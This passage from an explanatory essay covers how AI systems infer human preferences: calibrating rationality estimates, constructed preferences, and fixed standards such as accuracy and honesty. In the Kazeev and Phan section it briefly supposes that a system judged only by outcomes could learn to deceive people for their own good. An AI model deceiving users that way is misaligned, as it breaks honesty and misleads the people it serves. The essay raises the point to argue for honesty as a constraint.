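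Their method first gives her a goal, such as reaching squares of a certain colour on a grid. Because the goal is known, the system can measure how consistently she pursues it and fit a separate β for each kind of feedback. It then moves on to unknown goals, each time selecting the question expected to provide the most information.

The best kind of question depended on β even when β was the same for all three kinds. In simulations, careful people revealed more by demonstrating, and careless people by comparing. Someone demonstrating a route chooses among a huge number of possibilities, so a careless person may well choose one that reveals little about her goal. A comparison can offer her two routes that differ in a way that is relevant to that goal.

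Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved inferences from demonstrations, and it helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference to inferences from comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large these benefits would usually be.

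Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose someone slips and picks an option worth one unit less to her than the alternative, and the program is comparing her true reward function with its exact opposite. If the program assumes that β is 1, the slip favours the opposite by 2.7 to 1. If it assumes that β is 5, the ratio is 148 to 1, and the program becomes very confident in the wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when the true value is uncertain.

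Fitting β does not correct every bias. In the simulations, it helped when people thought only about the near future, but not when they overestimated their chances of a good outcome. The method also assumes that people answer questions about their own goals as well as they do about goals they have been given. The woman, for example, might do very well in the calibration, where she has no reason to be embarrassed about heading for a blue square, and then mislead the system about sweets.

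### What a correction should aim at

If a person has a settled preference, a correction should bring the estimate closer to it. But many people have only wishes they have never weighed against each other, and researchers disagree about what would count as measuring those correctly.

Stuart Armstrong argues that we partly construct a preference when we measure it. He proposes starting with the simple preferences people have when they imagine two situations that differ in one way, such as being rich or poor. A system would find these by asking short questions, because long conversations could create new preferences. It would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, adjust the weights to reflect what they would like to want, and combine the preferences into a single utility function.

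Suppose the woman's liking for sweets has a weight of 6 and her wish to be healthy has a weight of 4. She also wishes that cravings influenced her less. If a procedure uses this wish to halve the weight on sweets, that weight falls to 3 and health outweighs sweets. If it reduces the weight by only a quarter, to 4.5, sweets still outweigh health. Both procedures are consistent with everything she said, and on Armstrong's account she had no overall preference beforehand that could show which is right.

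This account still allows for ordinary mistakes. If she wants to marry a man only because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy, the system should keep the wish to be happy and drop the wish to marry him. But when two reasonable procedures disagree, we have nothing further to check them against. Armstrong hopes that such procedures would at least all avoid disasters, because people have strong preferences against those. This seems plausible, but it would not help an assistant decide what to put in her shopping basket. He also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer.

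Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct their preferences, but they conclude that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. A preference for one answer over another is only a ranking. Without knowing a person's reasons for it, a system can't tell how she would judge something new. For example, she may later reject a more pleasant but less honest answer if she chose the first one for its honesty, but not if she chose it because it was short.

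They also argue that people sometimes have no ranking of their options. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is likely to be poor and moving to a rich country where she would have no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. A method that must give each option a number will produce a ranking anyway, and more data will make that ranking look more certain.

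Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as being a good assistant, and that the people affected agree on those standards. A developer would then ask raters whether an answer meets the standard, not whether they like it. This would make it clearer what counts as an error in a rating, but raters would still have to interpret words such as "helpful". The main difficulty is that people may not agree on the standards, or may agree on bad ones.

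Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry about this last possibility in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. If people who tolerate bribery help to negotiate the standards, those standards may permit it. So they want to fix some standards in advance. They argue that AI systems should aim for competence, within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Developers could adapt everything else to what different people and cultures want.

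They choose these standards because each can be checked against something other than people's approval. We can compare a factual claim with the evidence, and a business plan with how the business turns out. We can test honesty by checking whether the confidence a system expresses is justified by its own internal probabilities. This can avoid the main weakness of the trusted subsample. If the company wants to know how often its chatbot is accurate, it can use checked facts as the trusted labels, so that the raters' liking for confident answers won't affect the result.

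Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a constraint rather than one goal among several, because lies can have good results. If a doctor exaggerates how well a treatment works, more patients may keep taking it. A system judged only by outcomes could therefore learn to deceive people for their own good.

The main objection is that these standards also come from a particular culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defence of the standards belongs to a tradition, but reply that the standards still differ from beliefs such as those about the proper roles of men and women, because accuracy doesn't change when public opinion does. This is a good reason to think we can measure accuracy without asking people what they prefer, but it does not show that accuracy should come first when people want something else. To defend that, they appeal to what people would want from AI on reflection, which is itself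 a claim about preferences.

Fixed standards also leave much of the measurement problem unsolved. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines which outcomes count as success, so a system cannot be competent until it knows that goal. An accurate and honest assistant would tell the woman how much sugar is in the chocolate without exaggerating the danger, but it would still have to work out how much chocolate she wants to eat.
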